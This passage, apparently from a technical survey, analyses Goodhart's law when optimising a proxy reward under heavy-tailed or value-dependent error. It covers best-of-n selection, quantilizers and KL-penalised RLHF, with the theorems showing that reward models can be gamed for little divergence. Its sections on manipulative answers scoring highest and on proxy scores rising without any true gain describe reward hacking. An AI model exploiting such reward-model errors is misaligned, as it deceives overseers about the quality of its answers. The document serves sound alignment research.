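A more accurate proxy delays the downturn and makes it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the drop at n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02, so a developer who tested that proxy on pools of up to 100 would not have seen the downturn.

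When the error is large compared with the range of V, however, its size has little effect on the pool size n at which true value peaks. The decline starts roughly where r(t) starts to fall, at √ν times the error's scale. A pool needs about 1/P(T > √ν) candidates to reach that far, where T is a standard Student-t variable, which puts the peaks near n = 4, 11 and 26 for 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. For answers that are right half the time, Gui and colleagues calculated exact peaks at n = 5, 11 and 22 to 24, whether the error's scale was one or three times the gap in value between right and wrong answers. In that range, larger errors mainly reduce the true value at the peak.

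The heavy-tailed error doesn't have to be common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gets a Student-t error and all the others get Gaussian errors. As selection gets stronger, the answers with Student-t errors eventually supply nearly all the extreme scores, so the average true value still returns to the base average. But by Gui and colleagues' bound, these rare errors change the yield of best-of-100 by at most 1% of the range of V. Very strong selection does not recover here. It did recover when one answer in a hundred received exactly ten extra points, because those overrated answers still had Gaussian errors around their inflated scores.

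### When true value has no upper bound

The trichotomy does not cover true values that can be arbitrarily high, such as the profit from a project. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5 does. Like their Theorem 6 for light-tailed error, it concerns all options that score above a threshold t. It states that E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t grows, under these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
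- X is *subexponential*. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of the error, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to zero for some p greater than 1.

The limit of 2 in the second condition means that a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from just one of them being very large. Either error can be the large one, so the probability of such a sum is about twice the probability that a given one of them is that large. Subexponentiality is slightly stronger than heavy-tailedness, but Pareto and log-normal distributions satisfy it.

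To prove the theorem, Kwa and colleagues compare the true values of options above the threshold t with those in the base distribution. An option with true value v clears the threshold with probability P(X > t − v), where X is the error. They choose a margin h(t) that grows with t, but slowly enough that shifting t by h(t) hardly changes the probability that the error exceeds it. They then divide the options into four groups by true value.

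| True value | Effect on the average as t grows |
|---|---|
| Below −h(t) | Such options are increasingly rare to begin with, and the threshold makes them rarer still. |
| Between −h(t) and h(t) | The error's tail is nearly flat over this range, so all these options clear the threshold with almost equal probability and keep their base proportions. |
| Between h(t) and t − h(t) | These options need both a large true value and a large error, a combination so unlikely that their contribution vanishes even though each may be worth nearly t. |
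| Above t − h(t) | True value alone almost reaches the threshold, but this is so much rarer than an error of that size that the contribution vanishes. |

Nearly all the selected options therefore come from the second row, where the mix is the same as before selection. Suppose the true value V is a standard Gaussian, the error X has P(X > x) = 1/x², and the threshold is 100. An option worth 4 needs an error above 96, and one worth −4 needs an error above 104. The better option is only 17% more likely to clear the threshold. Options above the threshold have an average true value of about 0.02.

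The third condition matters in the last row. Options there are worth about t each, so they can raise the average even if they are rare. Their contribution to the average becomes negligible only if their share of the selected group falls faster than 1/t.

Kwa and colleagues simulated three heavy-tailed errors (Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, Student-t with 5, and log-normal), each with true values that were either Gaussian or Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom. In five of these six combinations, the winner's true value rose at first and began to fall at pools of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, Student-t error with 5 degrees of freedom against the heavier-tailed true values, it peaked only near the largest pools. They also tried a Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, and selection produced no clear gain at any pool size.

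Each point averaged only 100 trials, and V had a standard deviation of 2. If winners vary about as much as options in general, the standard error is around 0.2, which is small enough to show the overall rise and fall but not to locate the exact peaks. All the errors except the Lévy had half the standard deviation of the true values, so those proxies failed under strong selection even though their correlation with true value was about 0.9.

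### When true value is heavy-tailed too

If V is also heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from an extreme true value or an extreme error, not both. Suppose V and X are both Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom. A score of 20 is then 77 times as likely to come from one component at 20 and the other at zero as from both at 10. When both components are Gaussian, each usually contributes part of a very high score.

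*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when true value and error have identical heavy tails, an extreme score is equally likely to come almost entirely from true value or almost entirely from error. Half of the top-scoring options are therefore as good as they look, and the other half are ordinary. The average true value still grows as the threshold rises, but at half the rate it would if the scores were accurate.

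If V has a much heavier tail than the error, Theorem 5 applies with V and the error swapped. As selection gets stronger, the average error among the selected options returns to its base mean, so the growth in their scores comes from true value, which increases without limit even though the error is heavy-tailed.

Power-law tails show where the boundary lies. Suppose P(V > t) falls as t^(−a) and P(X > t) as t^(−b), with both exponents above 1. If V has the lighter tail (a > b), roughly t^(b−a) of the options above the threshold t are there because of their true value. Each of these is worth about t, so together they add roughly t^(1+b−a) to the average.

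| Exponents | Average true value above a high threshold t |
|---|---|
| a < b | Grows in proportion to t, with almost all of the score being true value |
| a = b, equal scale | Grows in proportion to t, at half the rate |
| b < a < b + 1 | Grows without limit, but more slowly than t |
| a = b + 1 | Settles at a level above the base average |
| a > b + 1 | Returns to the base average, as in Theorem 5 |

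A heavier error tail is therefore not enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart. If a = 2.5 and b = 2, large errors are more common than equally large true values, and increasingly so at larger sizes, but the average true value still grows as √t. The gain comes from a shrinking share of the selected options, whose true values are increasingly large. This pattern might be acceptable to a venture fund but not to a developer whose users each see one answer.

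### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring fraction α. In their *weak* Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero and further selection is useless, while in the *strong* form it becomes negative and further selection is harmful. They assume independent error in both cases.

Exponential error is a clear example of the weak form. If the true value V is uniform between 0 and 1, then among options that score above 1, the correlation between score and true value is exactly zero. The average true value is constant there, so selecting for even higher scores doesn't raise it. That average is 0.58 when the error has mean 1 and 0.90 when the error has mean 0.1, compared with a base average of 0.5.

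Power-law error gives the strong form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that this happens because, under a power law, the higher the threshold an error exceeds, the further it tends to exceed it. If the error density falls as x^(−4), an error known to exceed x averages 1.5x. With a threshold score of 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and such options score 15 on average when they do. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, and such options score 14.5 on average when they pass. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. For very small errors, the correlation between value and score in the top fraction can reach about −0.5 before it returns to zero.

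From this analysis they suggest selecting no more strictly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of answers, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. A correlation of 0.99 then permits selecting the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from a limit in which a power-law error becomes very small, and it can be far too cautious elsewhere. In the ±1 example the correlation is 0.5, so the rule would forbid any selection, yet the top fifth of answers yield 0.76. In Gui and colleagues' simulation with 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the rule would stop at the top third, but best-of-n kept improving up to n = 32, which has the same KL divergence as selecting the top 8%.

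El-Mhamdi and Hoang also find that when true value follows a power law, selection must be stronger before it fails. With density exponents of 7 for V and 3.5 for X, and an error whose standard deviation was 1/256 that of V, the correlation turned clearly negative only among the top one in four million options.

When the error has the heavier tail but the exponents differ by less than 1, the correlation is positive. This agrees with the table above, where average true value keeps growing in that range. Their theorem for this case incorrectly states that the correlation turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail, except for a boundary case that it leaves out. The mistake is that they give the constant in their formula the wrong sign for exponents that differ by less than 1.

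The numerical results for log-normal error are also doubtful. They suggest that true value rises, falls and then rises to a new high, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that their computation may be unreliable. If true value is bounded, the trichotomy rules out a lasting recovery, because under log-normal error average true value must eventually return to its base level.

### Harmful compared with milder selection

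Under independent error, hard selection does at least as well on average as picking at random, even when there is a negative correlation among the top scorers. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the one-step proof as an exercise. An option worth v clears a threshold t with probability P(X > t − v). This probability never falls as v rises, so the options above the threshold are at least as good on average as the base distribution. The runner-up argument used for Theorem 6 extends the result to argmax.

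The strong form of Goodhart's law is consistent with this result because it compares strict selection with milder selection. In the ±1 example, tightening a quantilizer from 18% to 0.1% reduces its yield from 0.76 to 0.28, a large loss that still leaves the yield above zero. The guarantee depends on independence, and strong selection can end below the random average when worse options have more variable errors.

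### Quantilizers with a very small q

Theorem 5, like Theorem 6, applies directly to quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues note that selection above a threshold could describe a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions. Such an agent fails if the proxy score it requires is high enough. A quantilizer picks at random within the top fraction q, so it doesn't favor the most extreme scores in that group, but if q is tiny, every option in the group has an extreme error.

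In the ±1 example, switching from best-of-n to a quantilizer helps little once selection is strong. Under both rules, the gain in true value goes to zero as selection gets stronger, in proportion to q^(1/3) for the quantilizer and n^(−1/3) for best-of-n. At equal KL divergence, the quantilizer's gain approaches 1.17 times that of best-of-n.

Rescaling the scores to shrink the outliers does not help either, since both rules use only the ranking. Capping the scores does change the choice, because it creates ties. If the developer in the example caps all scores at 1.35 and breaks ties at random, best-of-n picks at random among the candidates that reach the cap. As n grows, its yield approaches 0.76 instead of zero. The cap turns argmax into a quantilizer with a q of 21%, and it helps only because it is low enough for many answers with ordinary errors to reach it. With a cap at 10, the yield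 would approach 0.29.

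## When the error depends on the option

The results so far assume that the error is independent of the true value. Without independence, strong selection can yield less true value than a random pick, even when the error has a light tail. A chooser who knows how the errors behave can correct for this and take the option with the highest corrected score, but the correction is only as accurate as the chooser's beliefs about the errors.

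### A smaller error can do more harm

Kwa and colleagues offer a counterexample to the idea that light tails are enough. True value V is a standard Gaussian. Options with V between −1 and 1, about two thirds of them, have a Gaussian error with variance 4. The other options have no error. Every error is therefore light-tailed and unbiased. If all options had the larger error, the average true value at score s would be s/5 and would grow without limit, but this no longer holds when the best and worst options have no error.

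| Score | Average true value, error only for V between −1 and 1 | Average true value, same error for all options |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |

An accurately scored option reaches a score of 5 only if it is worth 5, which is very rare. A mediocre option needs an error of four to six points to get there, or two to three standard deviations. At that score, mediocre options outnumber accurately scored ones by almost 5,000 to 1.

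In the limit, the average approaches 1 rather than returning to zero, as Kwa and colleagues thought it would. Within the mediocre group, the error is still Gaussian and independent of V, so higher scores still favour the better options. The recovery has little practical value, since only about one option in two million scores above 10. The correction doesn't change the example's main lesson that the average never exceeds a fixed ceiling, however hard the chooser selects.

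A quantilizer that takes the top 37% yields 0.74 when excellent options are scored more accurately, compared with 0.45 when all options have the larger error. If it takes the top 5%, the order reverses, and it yields 0.34 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. Under independent error, strong selection works partly because excellent options receive large overestimates as often as mediocre ones do. Scoring the excellent options more accurately removes that advantage.

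### The widest error wins

Gui and colleagues prove a general result they call "scale beats shift". Suppose true values lie in a bounded range, and an option worth v has a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). If σ is continuous and has a unique maximum at a value v* that options can take, then the average true value at score s approaches v* as s grows. The yields of best-of-n and the quantilizer approach v* too. If v* is below the base average, both rules end up worse than a random pick.

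To see why, compare how easily options of different value reach the score s. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density at s for an option worth v is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

When all options have the same σ, the s² term is the same for each, and the next term favours the option with the highest v. When σ differs, the s² term outgrows the others as s increases, and it is least negative where σ is largest. A very high score is then stronger evidence of a large σ than of a high v.

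Suppose half of a language model's answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1). The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad answers, because a few bad answers receive very high scores. The correlation between score and true value is 0.53. Answers that score 1.67 have an average true value of 0.59, the highest average for any score. An answer that scores above 3.57 is more likely to be bad than good, and one that scores 5 is bad 94% of the time.

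A quantilizer does best here at a q of about 35%, where it yields 0.52. At a q of 2.3% it yields exactly zero, the same as a random pick, because good and bad answers are equally likely to score above 3. At 0.4% it yields −0.64. Best-of-100 yields about −0.15, and the quantilizer with the same KL divergence yields 0.06. As under heavy-tailed error, milder selection helps more than switching from best-of-n to a quantilizer.

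Gui and colleagues tested the result in their simulated pools of 512 candidates, with the same range of true values (−√3 to √3) and six correlations as before. This time each option had a Gaussian error whose spread either rose or fell exponentially with its true value. The spread for the noisiest options was about 7.4 times that for the most accurate ones.

Yield was highest at n = 512 for all six correlations when the best options had the widest errors. When the worst options had the widest errors, yield peaked and then fell for the four correlations from 0.5 to 0.8. The peaks came at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32, and the drops from peak to n = 512 ranged from 1.939 to 0.600. No option is worth more than √3 (about 1.73), so the drop of 1.939 must have taken yield below zero, the average for a random choice. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, yield had not started to fall by n = 512, although the theorem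 implies that it eventually would.

Developers commonly judge reward models by rank accuracy, which is how often a score puts the better of two candidates first. In the failing case with a correlation of 0.8, rank accuracy was still 0.828.

An error that grows with |V| does not by itself cause the failure. Suppose the proxy multiplies each true value by a random factor, so that the spread is proportional to |V|. If the worst option lies further from zero than the best one, best-of-n converges to the worst. If the two lie equally far from zero, their spreads tie, and the next term in the formula favours the best. Gui and colleagues simulated this second case with uniform true values, and yield kept rising up to n = 512.

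When answers are simply right or wrong, the odds that an answer scoring s is right equal the base odds times p₁(s)/p₀(s), where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of scores among right and wrong answers. This holds however the error depends on the answer. At extreme scores, the group with the heavier tail dominates. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread dominates. Which group scores higher on average matters only if the spreads also match. Measuring the tail of the pooled errors therefore cannot settle whether strong selection is safe, because that depends on which options supply the tail.

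### When the chooser knows each option's spread

Sometimes the spread of the error differs between options for reasons unrelated to their value. An advertising platform, for example, estimates click rates more precisely for adverts it has shown more often. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, model this as a choice among n boxes, each holding a reward from the same unknown distribution. The chooser sees an unbiased estimate of each reward, with Gaussian error, and knows each error's standard deviation.

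Taking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible policy. The proof uses a pool in which about 6 ln n boxes have enormous errors and the rest have none. One of the noisy boxes almost always has the highest estimate, but that estimate gives almost no information about the box's contents.

Suppose there are 100 boxes, and each has a 1% chance of containing 100 and otherwise contains nothing. A random box is worth 1 on average. If the estimates are noisy for 28 boxes and exact for the other 72, picking the best of those 72 yields 51 on average. Taking the highest estimate among all 100 yields at most 4 on average, according to a bound from Azizzadenesheli and colleagues. When the top prize and its rarity both scale with n, the ratio of the best policy's expected value to argmax's grows in proportion to n.

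One remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to each error's standard deviation. Bax and colleagues showed earlier that a small penalty beats taking the highest estimate. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show that this method can also perform arbitrarily badly, even when the rewards have a light tail. In the pool they construct, every penalty is either so small that the noisiest boxes stay on top or so large that useful boxes with moderate errors fall below a few very precise ones.

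Their own rule discards the noisiest boxes. The chooser draws a fraction α at random between 0 and 1, keeps the fraction α of boxes whose errors have the smallest spread, and takes the one with the highest estimate. The chooser needs a random cut-off because whether a spread counts as large depends on how much the rewards vary, which the chooser does not know. The rule uses only the order of the spreads, not their sizes.

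The guarantee requires that a fraction c of the boxes have small errors. Specifically, their standard deviations must be at most

E[best of cn rewards] / (5√(2 ln n)).

The rule then yields at least c²/20 of what someone who could see inside every box would get. With 100 boxes, the condition limits the error to about a fifteenth of the expected best reward among the cn boxes. If half the boxes meet the condition (c = 1/2), the guarantee is only 1/80 of the ideal. But for a given c, the guaranteed share does not shrink as n grows, whereas argmax's share can fall towards zero. Some such condition is unavoidable, because when nearly all the errors are large, even a chooser who knows the reward distribution may do little better than a random pick.

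A chooser who knows the distribution of true values can do better by picking the option with the highest expected true value. For Gaussian true values with mean zero, an option's expected true value is its score times σV²/(σV² + σX²). This is the same factor as under equal errors, but each option now has its own σX, so the correction can reorder the options. If σV is 1, an option that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 has an expected true value of 2.4, while an option that scores 5 with an error of standard deviation 2 has an expected true value of 1.

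### When the spread varies but the chooser cannot see it

If the chooser cannot tell the noisy options from the precise ones, the relevant error distribution is a mixture of the options' individual distributions. This mixture can have a heavy tail even if none of its components does. The *AISC team report*, by a 2023 team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives an example with Gaussian errors whose standard deviations follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The team computed the average true value at each score, first for true values distributed uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, then for standard Gaussian ones. In both cases, as the score increased, the average true value rose at first and then decayed to the mean across all options.

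The mixture has a heavy tail because an error of size x can come from an unusually wide distribution instead of an unlikely draw from a narrow one. The most likely combination of the two makes the tail fall roughly as exp(−k·x^(2/3)) for some constant k, which is slower than any exponential. The standard deviation in this example is independent of true value, so the theorems for independent heavy-tailed error apply, and the average true value returns to the base mean rather than falling below it. If the standard deviations had an upper limit, the mixture would keep a light tail.

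The team also tried Laplace errors, multiplying each by the sixth power of an exponential random number to strengthen the effect. In another example, which they call a rollercoaster, errors come from three equally common sources, centred on −1, 0 and 1. When true values are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, an option that scores 0.45 is usually worth about 0.45, but one that scores 0.55 usually has an error of about 1 and is worth about −0.45. The calibration curve therefore rises and falls several times, so a higher score can mean a lower true value well before scores become extreme.

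### Ranking by expected true value

The general fix extends Smith and Winkler's advice. The chooser replaces each option's score with E[V | everything the chooser knows about the option] and picks the option with the highest result. This estimate can use any information that helps predict the error. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, the chooser can estimate expected true value from score and length together.

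With correct beliefs, argmax is again optimal on average, but applied to expected true value instead of the proxy score. Any rule that uses the same information, including a random one, picks each option with some probability. Its expected yield is therefore a weighted average of the options' expected true values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

In the example with good and bad answers, the corrected ranking puts the answer with the score closest to 1.67 first. With 100 answers, one will almost certainly score very close to that, so choosing the top-ranked answer yields about 0.59. This beats the best quantilizer, at 0.52, and best-of-100, at −0.15.

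In the same example, the correction can fail if the developer misjudges the spread of bad answers' scores. Suppose the developer believes the standard deviation of those scores is 1.2 when it is actually 2. The corrected ranking then ranks first the answer whose score is closest to 5.5. In about 97% of pools no answer scores that high, so the developer gets the top-scoring answer and most of the harm the correction should have prevented. A quantilizer with a q of 35% would have needed no estimate of either spread, though the developer would still have needed some reason to choose 35%.

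The *AISC team report* describes this as Goodhart's law at a second level. The estimated expected value is itself a proxy for the correct one, so maximizing it favours options that the estimate overrates. Adding a layer of beliefs about the estimate's errors would create the same problem one level higher. The team also points out that the best-looking options usually lie far from those whose true value the designers have observed, so choosing among them depends mainly on prior assumptions. In their simulated example, some actions have reliable scores and others have erratic ones. An agent that knew which were which would avoid the problem, but one with mistaken beliefs about them still picks overrated actions.

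*Embedded Agency* claimed that Bayes' rule overcomes the loss caused by imperfect correlation. Demski, who co-wrote it, later withdrew the claim. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he argues that the claim assumes an objectively correct prior, or at least that one of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly true. Real problems are usually more complicated than any model the chooser can write down. Demski thinks that calibration, meaning that estimates show no systematic bias a chooser could correct, matters more than having a Bayesian method. But a learner becomes calibrated only with experience, and it has the least experience with extreme scores.

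Spreading belief over many possible goals does not necessarily help either. Demski noted that if the true goal has less than half of the total weight, choosing the option with the highest average may sacrifice that goal completely to satisfy the others. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that such losses would be limited if the possible goals all steeply penalise the loss of any important ingredient. He agreed that the true goal must be among them. Both agreed that adding information about uncertainty can reduce the problem, but they left open whether this can eliminate it.

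The optimality proof and these objections are compatible. The proof applies to a chooser whose beliefs match the distribution that generates the options, and the objections are about how likely that match is for the options with the highest scores. Correcting the ranking is the better rule when the chooser has many past outcomes at similar scores, but it offers little protection when the top scores lie beyond past experience.

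### A classification without independence

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define four outcomes without assuming that the error is independent of true value. They consider all options that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Average true value approaches its maximum, and the score stays positively correlated with it |
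| Benign | Average true value approaches its maximum, but the correlation tends to zero |
| Weak | Average true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average true value falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi's earlier work with Hoang used "weak" and "strong" to describe what happens to the correlation, so the terms mean something different there. Under the new definitions, independent Gaussian error is benign. Catastrophic Goodhart is weak because the average true value returns to the base mean instead of falling to the minimum. The example in which bad answers have more erratic scores is strong.

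Majka and El-Mhamdi work through two kinds of dependence. In the first, V and X are jointly Gaussian with covariance c. The average true value at score s is

s · (σV² + c) / (σV² + σX² + 2c).

The assumption that V varies more than the error keeps the slope positive. Average true value then grows without limit, even though the correlation among selected options tends to zero. But if the error has twice the standard deviation of V and a correlation of −0.8 with it, the slope is −1/3, so each extra point of score lowers expected true value by a third of a point. Taking the lowest-scoring candidate would then be better than taking the highest.

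The conclusion that positive covariance lowers average true value holds only at a fixed score. Argmax and quantilization select by rank, and positive covariance also spreads the scores out, so the options they select have higher scores. If σV is 1 and σX is 0.5, raising the correlation between V and X from 0 to 0.5 lowers the slope of expected true value against score from 0.80 to 0.71, but raises the yield of any given quantilizer or best-of-n rule by about 6%.

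In the second case, the true value V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and less valuable options tend to have larger errors. The error has a power-law density with exponent b and smallest value η. Among options whose proxy value exceeds a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), which tends to zero, the lowest possible value, as m grows.

This average falls faster when b is larger, so Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter error tail makes the failure worse. That conclusion also depends on comparing tails at the same threshold m. At high thresholds, the fraction of options that clear m is also approximately (η/m)^(b−1), so a quantilizer with a very small q yields an average of about q for any b, compared with a base average of 1. At equal selection strength, the damage in the limit comes from the link between low value and large error, and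 the thickness of the tail makes no difference.

### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objects to modelling a proxy as true value plus random noise. She says the usual worry about proxies is that their relation to the goal changes from one domain to another. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dolls. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly skilful manipulation. She does not expect such effects to behave at all like independent noise.

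The calibration curve can represent part of this problem, since it falls at the top if manipulative answers receive the highest scores. But the curve does not cover options that the base distribution never produces, and an optimiser that invents new options may reach those.

A proxy can also fail without any randomness. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on several features and the proxy covers only some of them. Improving any feature uses limited resources, so maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

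In Neth's example, true value is x + y and the proxy is x. Neither feature can be negative, and resources limit the options to those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising x gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true value is about 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of x = y = 3, where true value is 6, but a small gain from x = y = 2, where it is 4. Neth uses the second case to argue against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that such optimisation must eventually do harm, since the outcome may still be better than the starting point if the neglected features cannot fall very far.

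The model fits the selection problem if the chooser draws options uniformly from those that resources allow. Average true value then rises with x to a peak of 5.1 at x = 3.74, around the 94th percentile of scores, and falls to 4.25 at the highest score. Choosing the highest score therefore yields less true value than choosing near the peak, but still more than the average of about 3.8 from choosing at random. The error here is −y, which depends on x only because a very high x leaves few resources for y.

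The toy model that Kosoy criticises assumes independence partly because more realistic assumptions made the proofs too difficult, and it cannot produce an outcome worse than a random pick. Its authors concede both points, but still consider it a reasonable approximation when the features that mislead a rater, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone, have little effect on quality. One of them adds that failures at extremes, where the proxy and the goal diverge, are probably more important overall than the kind they modelled.

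## Selection under a KL penalty or a KL limit

Best-of-n and quantilization choose among answers that a language model has already written. Developers can also train the model to write high-scoring answers in the first place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's ratings and then adjust the language model to maximise

E[U] − β·KL.

Here U is the reward model's score, KL is the divergence of the trained model's answers from the base model's, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. A smaller β means stronger selection. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes the objective as common to many reinforcement-learning methods. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors should be small.

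A KL penalty or limit works well when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Under heavy-tailed error it does not cap the score, so a model can reach an enormous average score while staying very close to the base distribution and gaining no true value.

### The optimum

The best policy multiplies each option's base probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Wang and colleagues credit this observation to a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a short proof. Let P₀ be the base distribution, Z the base average of exp(U/β), and P* the reweighted distribution. For any other distribution P,

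ln(P/P*) = ln(P/P₀) − U/β + ln Z.

Averaging over P and rearranging gives

E_P[U] − β·KL(P, P₀) = β ln Z − β·KL(P, P*).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is largest when P = P*, where it equals β ln Z. This argument requires Z to be finite. P* then also has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the base, so the same formula maximises the average score under a fixed KL limit.

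Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking of the scores, but the weight exp(U/β) depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and moving the top scores further apart can completely change the optimum without changing their ranking.

### Light-tailed error

Suppose V and X are independent and exp(X/β) and exp(V/β) both have finite means. The weight then splits into two factors:

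exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

The first factor changes only the distribution of V and the second only that of X, so the two remain independent after reweighting. True value therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on V itself with the same β. The error only increases the KL divergence, which is now the sum of one part from changing the distribution of V and another from changing that of X.

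If V and X are Gaussian with mean zero, their reweighted averages are σV²/β and σX²/β, and the total KL divergence is (σV² + σX²)/(2β²). The table uses σV = 1.

| Standard deviation of error | KL at β = 1, in nats | True value at β = 1 | True value with a budget of 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.32 |

Even in the easiest case, then, the effect of noise depends on whether β or the KL budget is fixed. At a fixed β, a noisier proxy moves the model further but leaves true value unchanged. Under a fixed KL budget, a noisier proxy lowers true value because more of the budget goes to increasing the error.

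Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats and yields a true value of 1.77 when σX = 1. The exponential weighting yields 1.90 at the same divergence. No other rule that chooses by score can beat this, because the exponential weighting maximizes the average score for a given divergence, and under Gaussian error true value is proportional to the average score.

As β shrinks, average true value never falls, because its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of V under the reweighted distribution. If V has no upper bound and the exponential averages are finite for every β, average true value grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this result as their Theorem 4, but their printed proof does not establish it. They leave out the normalising constant Z and, in the last step, assume the conclusion, that average true value is infinite. The factorisation above gives a valid argument.

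The theorem also needs a stricter condition than light tails, because Kwa and colleagues call any distribution light-tailed if it is not heavy-tailed, and that includes distributions with exponential tails. With Laplace error of scale 1, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, so the objective has no maximum. In the example where good answers are worth 1 and bad ones −1, true value at the optimum is tanh(1/β). As β falls towards 1, this approaches 0.76, the same plateau that threshold selection reaches under Laplace error.

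Independence matters as much as the tail. Take the earlier case in which the scores of good answers have a standard deviation of 1 and those of bad answers a standard deviation of 2. Averaging exp(U/β) within each group gives a true value of

tanh(1/β − 0.75/β²).

This peaks at 0.32 when β = 1.5, returns to zero at β = 0.75, and reaches −0.76 at β = 0.5. Weakening the penalty too far leaves the model worse than it was before training, even though all the errors are Gaussian.

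### A high average score for almost no KL

With heavy-tailed error, exp(X/β) has an infinite mean for every β, so the formula for the optimum no longer applies. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have as high a mean as one likes while its KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes.

The construction has three steps:

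1. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Scale up the probabilities of all scores above t by one common factor, so that together they have probability c/t.
3. Scale down the probabilities of all other scores to make room.

The move carries a probability of about c/t from ordinary scores to scores above t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)).

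If the tail is heavy, ln(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed per unit of gain in X tends to zero as the threshold t rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence per unit of gain levels off. With a Gaussian tail, the logarithm grows as t², so the KL divergence per unit of gain increases as t rises.

Suppose P(X > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10. Scores above t then average 1.5t, so the mean rises by about 15 at every threshold in the table.

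| Threshold t | Share of answers above t, before | After | KL, in nats | Most that a Gaussian V could gain for the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 1.45 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

Raising the mean of a Gaussian by 15 standard deviations would require a KL divergence of 112.5 nats. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the mean can grow without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero if the probability given to scores above t shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t as t increases. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and a probability of 1/t^0.8.

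### From scores to language models

The last column of the table comes from Theorem 2, which says that a light-tailed quantity cannot move far on a small KL budget. The identity for the optimum gives a quick proof. Replacing U by V shows that, for every β,

E_P[V] ≤ β·KL + β ln E₀[exp(V/β)],

where E₀ is the base average. If V is light-tailed, the right side is finite for a large enough β, so a bounded KL divergence means a bounded average. As the KL divergence shrinks to zero, letting β grow slowly brings the bound down to the base average. For Gaussian V, the best choice of β gives a maximum gain of σV·√(2·KL).

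Theorem 3 extends the first theorem from distributions of scores to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It relies on the fact that, in RLHF, adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the score depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply each whole text's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. The KL divergence between the new and original distributions of texts then equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. A model can reproduce any distribution of texts by giving each next token its conditional probability under that distribution, so a model with the required average score and divergence exists.

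Corollary 1 combines these results for the case where true value is light-tailed but the errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed. In this case, there are models whose average proxy score goes to infinity as their KL divergence from the base model goes to zero, while their true value approaches a level no higher than the base model's. Theorems 1 to 3 do not assume that error and true value are independent.

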